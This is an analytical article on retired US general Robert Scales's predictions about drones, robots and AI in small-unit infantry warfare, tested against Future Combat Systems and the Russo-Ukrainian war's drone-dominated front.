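# Robert Scales's predictions of robotic small-unit warfare and the future infantry squad

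## Who Robert Scales is and what he predicted

Robert H. Scales is a retired United States Army major general and military historian. Since the 1990s he has argued that drones, robots, precision weapons and, in his later essays, artificial intelligence would let small infantry units do work that once took a brigade of several thousand soldiers. He graduated from West Point in 1966, served in Vietnam as an artillery officer and won the Silver Star at the Battle of Hamburger Hill, according to the Pritzker Military Museum and Library. He holds a doctorate in history from Duke University. In the mid-1990s he led Army After Next, the Army's study of war around 2025, and then was commandant of the Army War College until the summer of 2000. His books include *Yellow Smoke* (2003) and *Scales on War* (2016). *Yellow Smoke* won him an ally in James Mattis, a Marine general who, by Scales's account,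 kept it beside him while commanding in Fallujah. As defense secretary, Mattis set up the Pentagon's Close Combat Lethality Task Force (in 2018, according to Scales) to improve small infantry units, and Scales became its senior adviser.

Scales's concern with small units goes back to Vietnam, where a North Vietnamese attack on a mountaintop firebase above the A Shau Valley killed or badly wounded 19 of his 55 soldiers. He described the loss in *Small unit dominance* (Armed Forces Journal, 2010) and called it mainly his own fault. Much of his later argument rests on a statistic from the same essay: infantry make up less than 4 percent of the Pentagon's uniformed manpower but have suffered about four in five American combat deaths in the wars since 1945.

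A squad is a small infantry unit, usually led by a sergeant, with two or three fire teams of about four soldiers each. In 2019 Scales gave its size as nine in the Army and 13 in the Marine Corps. Several squads form a platoon, and several platoons form a company of well over a hundred soldiers. The larger units, in ascending order, are the battalion, brigade and division. Close combat means fighting within range of the enemy's small arms and mortars, and infantry do most of it. An FPV (first-person-view) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from its camera, usually straight into the target. A ground robot is an uncrewed vehicle, remotely driven or partly autonomous, that carries loads, casualties, mines or weapons. Electronic warfare means jamming or faking the radio and navigation signals that drones and networks depend on. Fielding means issuing equipment to ordinary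 units for use, not just testing or announcing it.

### The claims in order of date

In 1995 General Dennis Reimer, then Army chief of staff, assigned Scales to study the far future. Scales explains in the preface to his *Future Warfare Anthology*, a 1999 essay collection, that his team chose the years 2020 to 2025 to avoid quarrels over current programmes and budgets. The team drew on history and recent wars, but most of its evidence came from large wargames in which a capable opposing side could win. The first game assumed that ground forces could fly from the United States straight into battle, until a government scientist stopped play to point out that physics and fuel ruled this out. The planners then had to add bases along the way, and air defences because enemy missiles could reach those bases. They needed more aircraft to carry all of this.

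Scales set out his main theory of the period in "Cycles of War", a July 1997 essay that he reprinted in the anthology. He argued that technology had shifted the advantage between attacker and defender since the mid-19th century. Rifles and machine guns favoured the defender, engines and radio restored the attacker's advantage, and guided weapons returned it to the defender. He predicted a fourth cycle in which information technology would again favour the attacker by increasing speed. By his figures, an information-age army would have to move ten times faster than the 20 kilometres per hour of existing mechanised forces.

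Twenty years later, in *Battle For Army's Soul Resumes*, Scales (2017) recalled more fully what the project had predicted: constant surveillance from above, tank-killing weapons for every infantryman, thousands of small missiles that soldiers could fire remotely from boxes, and armed drones circling overhead. This recollection is closer to the present than the 1997 essay, "Cycles of War", which predicted that many of the functions that support ground troops would move into space and did not include small drones.

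By 2009 he had turned to Iraq and Afghanistan, both of which he had visited. In *The Past and Present as Prologue*, Scales (2009) predicted that irregular wars, meaning wars against insurgents and similar forces, would last "for a generation or more to come". He saw no state that could soon match American fighting power. Most of what he wrote there about small units was advice. He wanted every small unit to have drones overhead to look over the next hill, uncrewed aircraft and ground robots to find the enemy in place of soldiers, and more infantry to ride in light, fast armoured vehicles. The 2010 essay contains even less forecasting. In it, Scales called for a national programme for small units and suggested reserving about 20 percent of the Pentagon's simulation budget for them. He also asked why, after nine years of war, soldiers still had no robots to carry heavy loads.

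*Scales on War* illustrated the advice with a scene, which Major James King retold in a review for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. Three squads from the same platoon are patrolling several miles apart. Every soldier has a radio and a body camera, an uncrewed vehicle hauls the packs, and a small drone flies ahead of each team. One drone spots an ambush and marks it with a laser, and a fighter aircraft destroys it with a guided bomb. Scales maintained that existing technology made all this possible.

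Scales made his boldest remark about numbers in the talk he gave at the Pritzker museum while Mattis was defense secretary. He told the audience that British officers in the First World War had debated whether to raise a regiment's allotment of machine guns from 12 to 16, 18 or 24, when the right number turned out to be two thousand. He then said that "the new machine gun is the drone."

In April 2018 Scales, in *Forecasting the Future of Warfare*, restated ten themes from *Yellow Smoke* and invited readers to judge how close his team had come. In shortened form they are:

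1. Make the speed with which forces reach a distant war a national priority, mainly by making them light enough to fly there.
2. Send the first forces as self-contained brigades of about 5,000 soldiers, and have them fight that way.
3. Keep moving by air after arrival, in the wider campaign and in single battles.
4. Hold an "unblinking eye" over the battlefield, a constant flow of information from uncrewed aircraft.
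5. Spread precision weapons down to the lowest units, until ground troops have the relative advantage in precise firepower that air forces enjoy.
6. Base doctrine on firepower and the control of areas, because enemies with precision weapons of their own will force armies out of lines and into scattered, roughly circular formations.
7. Add uncrewed air and ground vehicles to human scouts.
8. Combine all arms, from infantry to artillery and supply, at the lowest practical level.
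9. Keep close-combat soldiers together for years, as a "band of brothers", before sending them to fight.
10. Go beyond cooperation between the services to real dependence on one another.

In March 2019, Scales's essay *Tactical Art in Future Wars* described small units scattered across the battlefield and protected by distant sensors and weapons. They would have hand-carried lethal drones, load-carrying robots and an app for calling in strikes. Scales asked whether the technology existed to fight this way and answered, "Fortunately, yes, and soon." His September essay, *The Great Duality and the Future of the Army*, argued that new technology still favoured the defender, with few exceptions, and that ground forces moved no faster than in 1940. By his assessment, therefore, the fourth cycle he described in 1997 had not arrived. All of these claims predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine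 in February 2022.

### Forecasts, advice and the date of 2025

Nearly all ten themes are instructions to the Army. An army can reject good advice or follow bad advice, so its choices are weak evidence of whether Scales predicted the future accurately. Three of the themes contain forecasts. One is that enemy precision weapons will break up the front line, and another is that uncrewed vehicles will be able to substitute for human scouts. The third is about the basic unit of manoeuvre. Scales wrote that this was a division in the Second World War and a brigade in the 1991 Gulf War, and that "perhaps by 2025 it might be a company of all arms".

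That sentence has the only firm date attached to his picture of small units, and he hedged it twice. It is also about companies rather than squads. In 2019 he described a sergeant's squad commanding drones, distant artillery and robotic resupply, but the only date he gave was "soon". He called 2025 the date for "locking in" the ideas of Army After Next, by which he meant turning concepts into real units with real equipment, not just prototypes and demonstrations.

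### Future Combat Systems

The Army had already tried to build this force once. In October 1999 General Eric Shinseki, Reimer's successor, announced plans for a lighter army that could deploy quickly, and the equipment programme that followed was Future Combat Systems. The fullest independent account is RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), which the Army's acquisition chief requested after the programme failed. RAND traces many of the programme's assumptions to Army After Next and to wider Pentagon thinking about information in war.

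The plan covered whole brigades. It comprised 18 systems, a wireless network to connect them, and the soldier, which the Army wrote as "18+1+1". The systems included crewed vehicles, drones, ground sensors and remotely fired missiles. The ground robots included a Small Unmanned Ground Vehicle, a utility and logistics carrier called MULE, and an Armed Robotic Vehicle. The central trade-off was less armour for more information. Crewed vehicles had to weigh less than 20 tons so that a C-130 transport plane could carry them, and their crews were to survive by seeing the enemy first. RAND puts the planned cost at about $200 billion, which made it the largest acquisition programme the Army had ever attempted.

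Formal development of Future Combat Systems began in 2003. The Army restructured the programme in 2004 and again in 2007, while the estimated weight of the vehicles rose above the limit. The software grew from a planned 33.7 million lines of code to 114 million, according to IEEE Spectrum's *US Army's Future Combat Systems Program Formally Terminated*. The magazine also reports that General Peter Schoomaker, a former Army chief of staff, had put the odds of success at 28 percent. The Pentagon cancelled the programme on 23 June 2009. Defense Secretary Robert Gates objected that the new crewed vehicles did not reflect the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan about counterinsurgency and close-quarters fighting, and he disliked the single contract for the whole programme. Some components passed to other programmes.

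Scales attributes the failure of Future Combat Systems partly to what he calls early lock. An army that turns a concept into units before the technology is ready gets equipment that does not work. If it waits too long, it perfects the weapons of the last war. He thought Future Combat Systems came too early, Army XXI, a digital upgrade of the existing heavy force, came too late, and the wheeled Stryker vehicle came at the right moment, almost by accident. In his 2017 essay he called Future Combat Systems "a premature birth" and also blamed the attacks of 11 September 2001, which turned the Army towards heavy vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, and the hostility of officers devoted to tanks.

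RAND's findings support a good part of this. The technology was immature throughout the programme, and the two capabilities that mattered most, transport by C-130 and real-time intelligence for troops in contact, had the weakest technical grounding. RAND even judged the Army's intent "largely correct". Its account fits less well with Scales's belief that the concepts were right and only the timing was wrong. By 2009 most of the critical technologies had reached readiness level 6, which roughly means a prototype that works in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon still cancelled the programme. Iraq and Afghanistan had meanwhile shown that no intelligence achievable at the time could replace physical protection. The idea of trading protection for intelligence was therefore itself flawed, though Scales could still argue that better intelligence would make it work.

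RAND also criticises how the Army used wargames. Games are good at exposing problems, but the Army came to treat them as proof that its concepts worked. The criticism applies to Scales too, since games supplied most of his project's evidence. He had seen the danger himself, and complains in the 2018 essay that within a year of the first game, staff officers were drawing up organisation charts in more detail than anyone could justify.

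Early lock can excuse almost any failed forecast as a success that came too soon, which weakens it as a defence. Scales's own timing also shifts. In 2018 he wrote that most of the technologies missing in 2000 had matured 12 years later. His 2016 book describes the connected platoon as ready to go with existing equipment, and in 2019 he described the dispersed force as coming "soon". These statements cover somewhat different lists of equipment, so they do not flatly contradict one another, but together they make it hard to say when he expected the change.

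His facts about the episode also need checking. He says Army After Next was cancelled in 2008, but the Pentagon ended the programme that grew out of it in 2009. The $18 billion he says "went down the drain" is a figure for money lost, while RAND's $200 billion is for the programme as planned. He describes the slow deployment of Apache helicopters that embarrassed the Army in 1999 as Task Force Eagle's move to "Tusla, Albania", but RAND calls the force Task Force Hawk, and Tuzla is in Bosnia.

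### What he missed, and how to grade the rest

Scales frankly admitted the largest error in 2018, writing that "we completely missed the world after 9/11" and that his team had failed to foresee "a global terrorist state". American troops were in Afghanistan five years after the team's planning. The way it chose its enemies helps to explain the error. The team ruled out wars of conquest against Russia, China and Iran as unwinnable, and excluded the Americas, Africa and South Asia as regions without vital American interests. That left surrogates of the great powers and rogue states such as North Korea. The first game was a border clash with Russian surrogates in the Balkans, but the State Department wanted a less sensitive setting and pushed it north to Belarus.

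The 2009 monograph made the opposite error, and Scales has been less explicit about it. After failing to foresee the insurgencies, he predicted that they would continue for a generation. He thought China would probably keep to irregular methods and that any change would be obvious and leave time to respond. Ten years later he wrote that the Army again faced the prospect of catastrophic war with Russia or China.

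In the 2018 essay, Scales borrows a test from the historian Michael Howard, who held that the purpose of forecasting war is to avoid getting it terribly wrong. Almost anyone who expected more drones would pass. A stricter grade depends on whether the claim was specific enough to fail and whether it came true, by 2025 where Scales gave that date. It also depends on which army was involved. Ukrainian or Russian troops who fight as he described support his forecasts about war in general, but his forecasts about the US Army come true only if American units have the equipment. The type of weapon matters too. In the 2016 scene, the drone only finds the ambush and a crewed jet does the killing, so a squad that kills with its own small drones fits what he wrote in 2019 better than what he wrote in 2016.

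## Small dispersed units and the advantage of the defender

In March 2019, Scales based his case for the small unit on a claim about attack and defence: if sensors and precision weapons make it too dangerous to move in large numbers, an army has to fight in small units, and the squad matters more because little else can survive near the enemy. The war in Ukraine has since tested most of the steps in this reasoning.

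### The dispersed battlefield and the cone of impunity

Scales argued that long-range precision weapons, constant surveillance and armed drones would make attacking nearly as suicidal as it was in 1914. Troops would scatter and take cover, preferably in towns. An irregular checkerboard of small units would replace the continuous front line. Each unit might have to last for days without help, because artillery, medics and supplies would stay far to the rear. An attacker would have to destroy these units one at a time, and long-range weapons would kill anyone who came close enough to try.

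The infantry's job on this battlefield is to watch, choose targets and call in weapons from elsewhere. Scales wrote that a unit forced into a face-to-face firefight "might be considered to have failed", because the fight distracts it from that work.

Such a unit survives because of the "cone of impunity", a phrase Scales took from Bill Hix, a retired Army general. The cone consists of the distant intelligence, command and sensors that special operations teams already receive, together with armed drones, medical evacuation and resupply. Closer in, Scales wanted an "impenetrable sensor bubble" of drones, ground robots and body sensors to warn the unit of enemies still beyond the range of small arms and mortars.

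Scales recognised the main weakness of his scheme, which was that scattered units survive but cannot easily mass, as an army must to attack. He proposed flying light troops over and around the enemy's defences, but conceded that the Pentagon was a long way from having enough aircraft. He warned that the alternative was "stagnation and the attending horror of attrition war".

### The lesson of 1918

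Scales took his model of reform from the German army of the First World War. Machine guns and quick-firing artillery had made it hopeless to attack in lines. The German staff gathered ideas from sergeants and lieutenants, then trained squads and platoons to attack independently, go around strongpoints and push into the rear, which historians call infiltration tactics. Scales concluded from this that good ideas come from the front and that generals have to trust junior leaders. In his account, the tactics failed partly because men on foot could not advance fast enough.

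Scales gets some of his history wrong. He wrote that the Michael offensive of March 1918 came within a few dozen miles of Paris before newly arrived Americans stopped it. Michael fell mainly on the British, and British Empire and French troops halted it in front of Amiens. American divisions helped to stop a separate offensive that reached the Marne two months later. In the September 2019 essay, Scales put British deaths on a single day on the Somme at 24,000, but the accepted figure is a little over 19,000. He also wrote that France lost the 1940 campaign in six days, but it lasted about six weeks. These errors do little harm to the analogy. His account of Michael also leaves out evidence in his favour, since the attackers outran their guns and supplies before any large American force could have stopped them.

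### The empty battlefield in Ukraine

Much of the 2019 picture appears in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, published by RUSI and based on fieldwork that Jack Watling, a British land warfare analyst, carried out with Ukrainian units up to August 2025. Watling describes a belt about 30 kilometres deep in which Ukrainian drones systematically hunt Russian troops. Harding (2026), in *Ukraine front line reduced to 'robotic kill zone'*, reported that General Valerii Zaluzhny, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, gave the same depth in February 2026 and called the area a "robotic kill zone". CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* reports that vehicles can hardly move within 15 kilometres of the front.

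Large armoured formations have almost disappeared from this zone. According to RUSI, Ukrainian surveillance detected only 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometres of the front between 1 and 24 August 2025, compared with 470 on the southern axis alone in May 2023. Scales exaggerated the zone's depth when he wrote that no man's land was now "hundreds of miles deep". Drones strike depots and command posts as far as 300 kilometres behind the line, but ordinary movement is this dangerous only in a much shallower area.

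Infantry hold this ground in fighting positions of two or three people, dug into tree lines under overhead cover. Large numbers of infantry rarely meet in one place, and combat revolves around the squad. This is close to the checkerboard Scales imagined, in which distant weapons would cover the empty spaces, but some of the gaps in Ukraine exist because it lacks the soldiers to fill them. Watling found that a shortage of recruits had weakened the defences and let Russian soldiers slip through.

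Russian soldiers infiltrate in groups of two to five. Each carries several days of supplies and holds a thermal sheet or tent away from his body to hide his heat. He has a radio round his neck and a torch between his legs so he can see his feet. A command post follows him by drone and tells him where to go. Once enough men have gathered near the Ukrainian positions, they disrupt resupply and keep neighbouring posts from helping one another. When bad weather grounds many of the drones, larger groups rush forward on motorcycles, buggies and sometimes armoured vehicles, along the boundaries between Ukrainian units.

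This resembles the movements of 1918, but the German method depended on trained squads whose leaders made their own decisions, which was the quality Scales most admired. Russian command posts direct their men individually, and Watling reports that poor training and disregard for their lives keep the men from gaining experience. Ukrainian company headquarters also watch and coordinate their infantry by drone. Scales expected isolation to push decisions down to sergeants, but drone video can just as easily let headquarters take those decisions back.

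### Why the cone failed

Scales described the cone mostly as something one side has. In Ukraine both sides have drones overhead, so a small unit watching for targets is also a target. Russian forces attack the protective system directly, searching for drone pilots, jamming equipment, radars and command posts and hitting them with artillery, glide bombs and drones. Ukrainian pilots then have to work further back, which shortens their reach over the front and leaves gaps for infiltrators. The pilots also cannot escape quickly, because a reconnaissance drone team's equipment can weigh up to 1.5 tonnes.

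Troops are in the most danger when they have to move. Watling explains that a defender often finds it easier to hit the troops bringing supplies than the troops in contact. Ukrainian assault units exploit the same weakness against Russian defenders. Before an attack, they use drones to scatter mines and metal spikes along the routes into the Russian-held sector, break up the roads with delayed-action munitions, and send FPV drones after anyone who still tries to pass. It is enough for the Russians to lose as many troops in each rotation as they bring in, even if some still get through.

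A unit under this pressure cannot rely on the quick deliveries that Scales compared with Amazon's. Supplies arrive mostly at night, increasingly by robot, and a casualty often needs two to three hours to reach a medical post after the evacuation vehicle arrives at the meeting point. Most Ukrainian brigades also have little chance to rotate their infantry out of the line. Scales was right to expect that small units would have to endure alone for days, but wrong about their "impunity".

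Small Wars Journal describes a "dispersion paradox". Russian assault teams spread out, moved at night and used jamming, yet Ukrainian reports put Russian losses at about 1,200 a day in late December 2025, and British defence intelligence confirmed more than 1,000 a day. Dispersal therefore does not make an attack safe, but it may still have reduced Russian losses, because the same troops might have died faster in columns. The losses may also reflect the fact that Russia was attacking along a long front with badly trained men.

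### Restoring the attack

The war offers little support for Scales's hope of movement by air. On the first day of the invasion, Russian helicopters landed airborne troops at Hostomel airport outside Kyiv. Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, say the operation failed because Russia could not link the landing with ground forces and supplies. If so, Hostomel is evidence against badly supported air assaults more than against air assault itself. But the sky has since become more dangerous. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, points out in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) that control of the high air no longer brings control of the air just above the ground, where small drones fly. The point is about air superiority in general, but transport helicopters have to pass through that low layer to land troops.

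In February 2024 the US Army cancelled its planned armed scout helicopter, a decision that fits Scales's call for uncrewed scouts. General Randy George, its chief of staff, cited Ukraine as evidence that drones and satellites had changed reconnaissance from the air. But the army kept the tiltrotor transport it had selected in December 2022 to replace part of its Black Hawk fleet. The tiltrotor is designed to fly about twice as far and twice as fast as the Black Hawk, which fits Scales's call for faster transport. Ordinary helicopters already exceed the 200 kilometres per hour that Scales demanded of an information-age army in 1997, so speed in flight was never the main obstacle. An army needs enough aircraft to carry large formations, and places to land that enemy drones are not watching.

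Some Ukrainian units have found a way to attack on the ground. They first locate the enemy's drones, guns and supply routes around one small sector, then cut the sector off and wear down its defenders. Next they pin the survivors with FPV drones and suppress them with artillery and jamming. Infantry then clear the trenches with grenades, supported by tanks and armoured carriers in platoon strength. The operation usually takes five to ten days. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* describes the underlying pattern, in which forces disperse, concentrate quickly to take an objective, and disperse again.

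Ukrainian officers told Watling that successful attacks of this kind lose about 5 percent of the force in good terrain and 10 percent in bad, compared with up to half in failed attacks that do not use the method. The comparison is biased in the method's favor because it sets successes against failures, and the units using it are among Ukraine's best. Even so, the evidence counts against the claim that light forces can gain speed only by air, at least for small local attacks. Soldiers still had to enter the trench, which also counts against treating close combat as a failure.

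The defender's advantage is not absolute, since attackers can also gain ground where they win the local contest between drones. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukrainian forces won such a contest in Dnipropetrovsk Oblast in February 2026 and then counterattacked. In April, David Petraeus, the retired American general and former CIA director, said in CBS News' *Ex-CIA director David Petraeus says U.S. needs to learn whole new concept* that Ukraine had made greater incremental gains than Russia over the previous two months. But neither side had restored the fast, deep advance that Scales wanted.

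### Whether Scales changed his mind

The ten themes put speed first and movement by air third, yet by September 2019 Scales favoured the defence. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because his 1997 theory of cycles also gave the defender the advantage for the time being. The theory proposed speed as the way to overcome that advantage, and Scales still wanted speed for that purpose in March 2019.

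His view of information technology did change. In 1997 he expected it to let an attacker see the enemy clearly, leave most supplies behind and move too fast to be caught. In September 2019 he wrote that artificial intelligence would make the battlefield transparent and allow "near perfect targeting of mechanized forces". In this view, better information helped the side that stayed still and waited for something to move. He did not mention his 1997 forecast.

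His view of dispersal changed even more sharply. *Future Warfare*, the revised edition of his anthology (Scales, 2001), included an essay from 2000 in which the enemy dispersed. Scales argued that American ground troops would destroy the enemy's units one by one if they stayed dispersed, and that precision weapons would destroy them if they massed. He called this "Check and checkmate". In 2019 he recommended much the same dispersed arrangement to American forces and judged it almost impossible to attack. The two essays can both be right only if the outcome depends on which side has the better sensors and weapons, an advantage he gave to American attackers in the first essay and American defenders in the second. He did not work through the case of Ukraine, where both sides have enough sensors and weapons to force the other to disperse.

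### Biddle and the argument over a revolution

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, doubts that the new weapons have changed war as much as this account implies. In his book *Military Power* (2004), he traced modern tactics to the same years of the First World War that interest Scales. Armies learned to survive heavy firepower by dispersing, using cover and concealment, and closely coordinating infantry, armour and artillery. Biddle holds that these methods still decide battles.

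Biddle applied the argument to Ukraine in Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023). Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half their original tanks in a year and a half, but Germany lost 113 percent of its starting number in 1943, and Britain lost 98 percent in four days at Amiens in 1918. He also estimated that Ukrainian artillery caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First, which he saw as a steady rise over a century rather than a sudden break.

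These figures date from August 2023, before Ukraine greatly expanded drone production in 2024. A count of casualties per shell cannot show a shift from shells to drones, which caused most losses by 2025. Tank loss rates likewise omit the tanks that commanders no longer dare to send forward. The fall from 470 sightings to 23 suggests a change that Biddle's measure would not capture. However, the Ukrainian assault method is close to what he would prescribe.

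Antonio Salinas, a US Army officer, and Jason LeVay, who teaches at the Army's staff college, argued in *Military Revolutions from the Spanish Tercio to First-Person View Drones* (May 2025) that cheap drones could find hidden troops and get behind cover, so even Biddle's system might be starting to fail. They withdrew the claim in February 2026, arguing that drones flourish in Ukraine because Russia cannot conduct combined-arms operations or control the air, and that an army able to move quickly would overrun the drone pilots. They said they had changed their minds because of reading military history, not because the war had changed, so the retraction offers a new argument but no new evidence. General Nick Carter, a former head of the British armed forces, had made a similar argument a month earlier in *A New Way of Warfare Requires More Than New Tech* (2026), writing that drones had substituted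 for the artillery and infantry Ukraine lacked and had so far produced only stalemate.

Zagorodnyuk replies that a revolution occurs when established methods stop producing the results armies expect, even if the old weapons remain in use. He thinks this has happened to massed manoeuvre under friendly air cover. He accepts that scarcity pushed Ukraine towards drones, but denies that the lessons therefore apply only there. Nobody has yet seen a well-trained army with a strong air force attack through a zone like Ukraine's, so the sceptics' best counterexample remains hypothetical. Eliot Cohen takes a middle position in his introduction to Jones and Daniels's *War and the Modern Battlefield* (2025). He writes that war usually changes through both steady growth and sudden jumps, and that gradual evolution alone no longer explains the present.

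Scales is closer to Zagorodnyuk on the weapons' effects and closer to Biddle on the remedy, which he and Biddle both see as better tactics and better infantry. He gave less weight to the competence of the army using the weapons. In September 2019 he said Russia had networked missiles and drones that could strike an American force throughout its depth, and claimed that Desert Storm, the American-led air and ground campaign against Iraq in 1991, would have failed against Russian troops. That claim is hard to accept after Russian columns outran their supplies on the road to Kyiv in 2022.

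### Tactics and politics

A different objection is that winning small fights may not win wars. In *Strategy, Civil–Military Relations, and the Political Nature of War*, a review of *Scales on War* for The Strategy Bridge, Colin Steele found the book strong on tactics and weak on strategy. Scales wanted American squads never to face a fair fight. Steele answered that targeted killing is already the most unfair fight possible, and that it had not achieved the United States' political aims. He thought Scales said almost nothing about how better squads would lead to a better outcome, or whether Congress would pay for them.

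Scales knew the principle, since he and the Marine general Paul Van Riper had quoted the Prussian theorist Clausewitz on war as an instrument of policy in a 1997 essay. In March 2019 he wrote that "superb tactics will not make up for bad strategy". Steele's complaint still holds, because Scales's remedies are nearly all tactical: better sensors, more cohesive squads and faster movement. They could have saved many soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan without giving either country a government that could survive without American troops.

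## Drones, precision weapons and AI in the hands of the squad

A scattered, hidden squad is of little use unless it can destroy targets beyond the range of its rifles. In March 2019 Scales described how it would do this. A drone or ground sensor finds a target. The squad leader opens a "fires app" on a device like a smartphone and touches one icon, which sends the weapon all the data it needs, and the strike follows "in seconds rather than hours". The app would replace the large multi-service staff that had to arrange each strike, so "decisions formerly made by colonels must be made by sergeants". The squad would also carry its own precision weapons: small lethal drones, guided mortar rounds and grenades, and a rifle sight with the "one-shot-one-kill" accuracy of a tank's gun.

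He went further that June in a talk to the arms industry, reported by Army Times. He imagined a squad spotting a Russian force 100 kilometres away and calling in so much fire that the Russians would have to leave their vehicles to survive. He said a quadcopter from Walmart already contained the necessary technology and the obstacle was "an organizational and bureaucratic problem".

The 100-kilometre example is the weakest part of the claim. No squad can see that far, so the sensor and the weapon would both belong to someone else, and a headquarters could connect them without the squad. The idea makes more sense within about ten kilometres, the range of a squad's own drones.

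### Ukraine's strike software

Ukraine has something close to the app. Its battlefield software, Delta, combines drone video, satellite images, phone clips and soldiers' reports. *How drones, data, and AI transformed our military* (Zaluzhnyi, 2025) explains that AI sorts this material, and Delta holds a list of identified and proposed targets for the units best placed to attack them. *Tactical Reconnaissance Strike in Ukraine* (2025), by US Army lieutenant colonel Garrett Searle, describes similar programs for phones and tablets. One of them, GIS Arta, nicknamed "Uber for artillery", connects whoever sees a target directly to the guns.

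Some decisions have also moved down to sergeants. Small Wars Journal's *Distributed Combat Power* (2026), by an American who served with the US mission that assists Ukraine, describes squad and platoon leaders who first try to find and hit a target with their own drones. If they cannot, they pass it to headquarters through Delta. Junior leaders have more freedom in this account than in Watling's, where company headquarters watches and coordinates the infantry by drone. Practice probably varies between brigades, and *Distributed Combat Power* describes the decentralisation as uneven.

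Kyiv can also steer these choices indirectly. Units earn points for each verified strike and exchange them for drones, ground robots and jammers, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. A sergeant may choose the target, but the ministry sets how many points it is worth. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* reports that the points are meant to make drone crews hunt priority targets.

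Drone strikes are slower than Scales expected. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months on an FPV team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) puts the time from request to strike at about 15 minutes in the best conditions, compared with less than five for a good mortar crew. His team sometimes waited half an hour for a free radio frequency. Zaluzhnyi wrote that an attack often follows a sighting "within seconds", which is plausible if an armed drone is already overhead. Otherwise, software can shorten the request but not the flight, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs six minutes to cover ten kilometres.

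### How much of the damage drones do

The most widely quoted estimate is that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. It comes from Watling and Reynolds's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a RUSI study published in February 2025. The two researchers had visited Ukrainian brigades and assault units in November 2024 and January 2025, and they described their report as field notes, not an academic study. Their estimate therefore rests largely on what Ukrainian soldiers told them.

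Later writers often cite the earlier RUSI figure as a share of casualties, which it does not measure. A newer RUSI report attributes 70 percent of Russian deaths and injuries to drones, according to Harding (2025) in *West 'poorly equipped' for future drone wars*. Ukrainian officials credited drones with 80 percent of the targets destroyed in 2025, as Osborne reported in *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes*. By June 2026 the ministry's figure was over 90 percent of targets hit, according to *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (2026).

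The official figures are better documented than most wartime claims because Ukraine requires video of every strike, but they probably still exaggerate the drones' share. A drone films its own attack, while an artillery hit counts only if something else records it. Jajcay adds that most of his team's sorties went against targets that a mortar or a bomb-dropping drone had already struck, so some videos show a second hit on the same target. Strikes also don't always kill. The 800,000 that the ministry reported for the first half of 2026 killed or seriously wounded about 167,000 soldiers, or roughly one for every five strikes.

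The growth in successful strikes is harder to dismiss, because the ministry counted the same way throughout. Strikes rose from 105,800 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June, according to the Kyiv Independent (2026). Even if the ministry overcounted heavily, small drones now do most of the damage near the front. Scales was right about this in 2019, when it was far from obvious.

### Several drones for each hit

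Watling and Reynolds also found that between 60 and 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill. At those rates, pilots must launch an average of 2.5 to 5 drones for each one that arrives, and destroying an armoured vehicle usually takes more than one arrival. Scales used "one-shot-one-kill" to describe rifle sights rather than drones, but the drone, the squad's main precision weapon in Ukraine, falls well short of that standard.

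Jajcay's own records show slightly better results. Of his team's sorties, 43 percent hit the intended target and exploded, which is 2.3 drones per hit. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent. In about 10 percent, the drone hit but the warhead did not go off. Ukrainian jamming accounted for another 3 percent and interference from other drones for at least 3 percent more, which leaves about a tenth for crashes, flat batteries and other causes. These figures exclude the quarter of drones that had faults and could not take off, as well as missions that the team refused because of weather, faults or jamming. With those included, only 20 to 30 percent of requests ended in a hit.

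He concluded that NATO armies should probably not buy FPV drones, and should invest in mortars and a few better guided weapons instead. A sortie cost about $500 and a mortar shell less than $100. But these are costs per shot rather than per hit, and unguided shells miss too. Five $500 drones are still a cheap way to stop a tank. Wasted drones matter more to a squad that has to last for days on what it can carry, as Scales envisioned.

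Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at RUSI, has warned Western forces against relying on drones as heavily as Ukraine does. The Forces News article *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles* reports that he based the warning partly on problems Ukrainian forces have had with drones.

### Jamming and the replies to it

An ordinary FPV drone needs two radio links, one to carry the pilot's commands and another to bring back the picture. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies. If the noise is stronger than the signal at the receiver, the pilot loses control of the drone or loses the picture. Flying low makes the links easier to jam, because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone nears its target. Jamming can also disrupt an attack earlier, by cutting off the scout drone that finds the target or the network that reports it.

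Armies cannot jam freely because their own drones use many of the same frequencies as the enemy's. When Jajcay's side switched on its jammers, his team sometimes could not fly for hours. Ukrainian infantry carry small jammers and often turn them on when they hear a drone, before they know whose it is. *Distributed Combat Power* describes squads with chest-mounted drone detectors, and drone teams that check which frequencies are clear before an attack and retune their equipment. In his 2019 essay, Scales mentions electronic warfare only in passing, as one of the fashionable new dimensions of war, and does not ask whether the squad's app and drones would stay connected.

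A fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone makes its link impossible to jam. It also lets a drone land beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle. But the cable can snag, and the drone cannot easily circle or turn back. In 2025, ten kilometres of cable roughly doubled the drone's price. If fibre had saved every sortie that Jajcay's team lost to jamming and interference, and changed nothing else, the hit rate would have risen from 43 to about 68 percent, or 1.5 drones per hit. At double the price per drone, each hit would still have cost more than before, but fibre is worth the extra money where jamming stops radio drones from flying at all.

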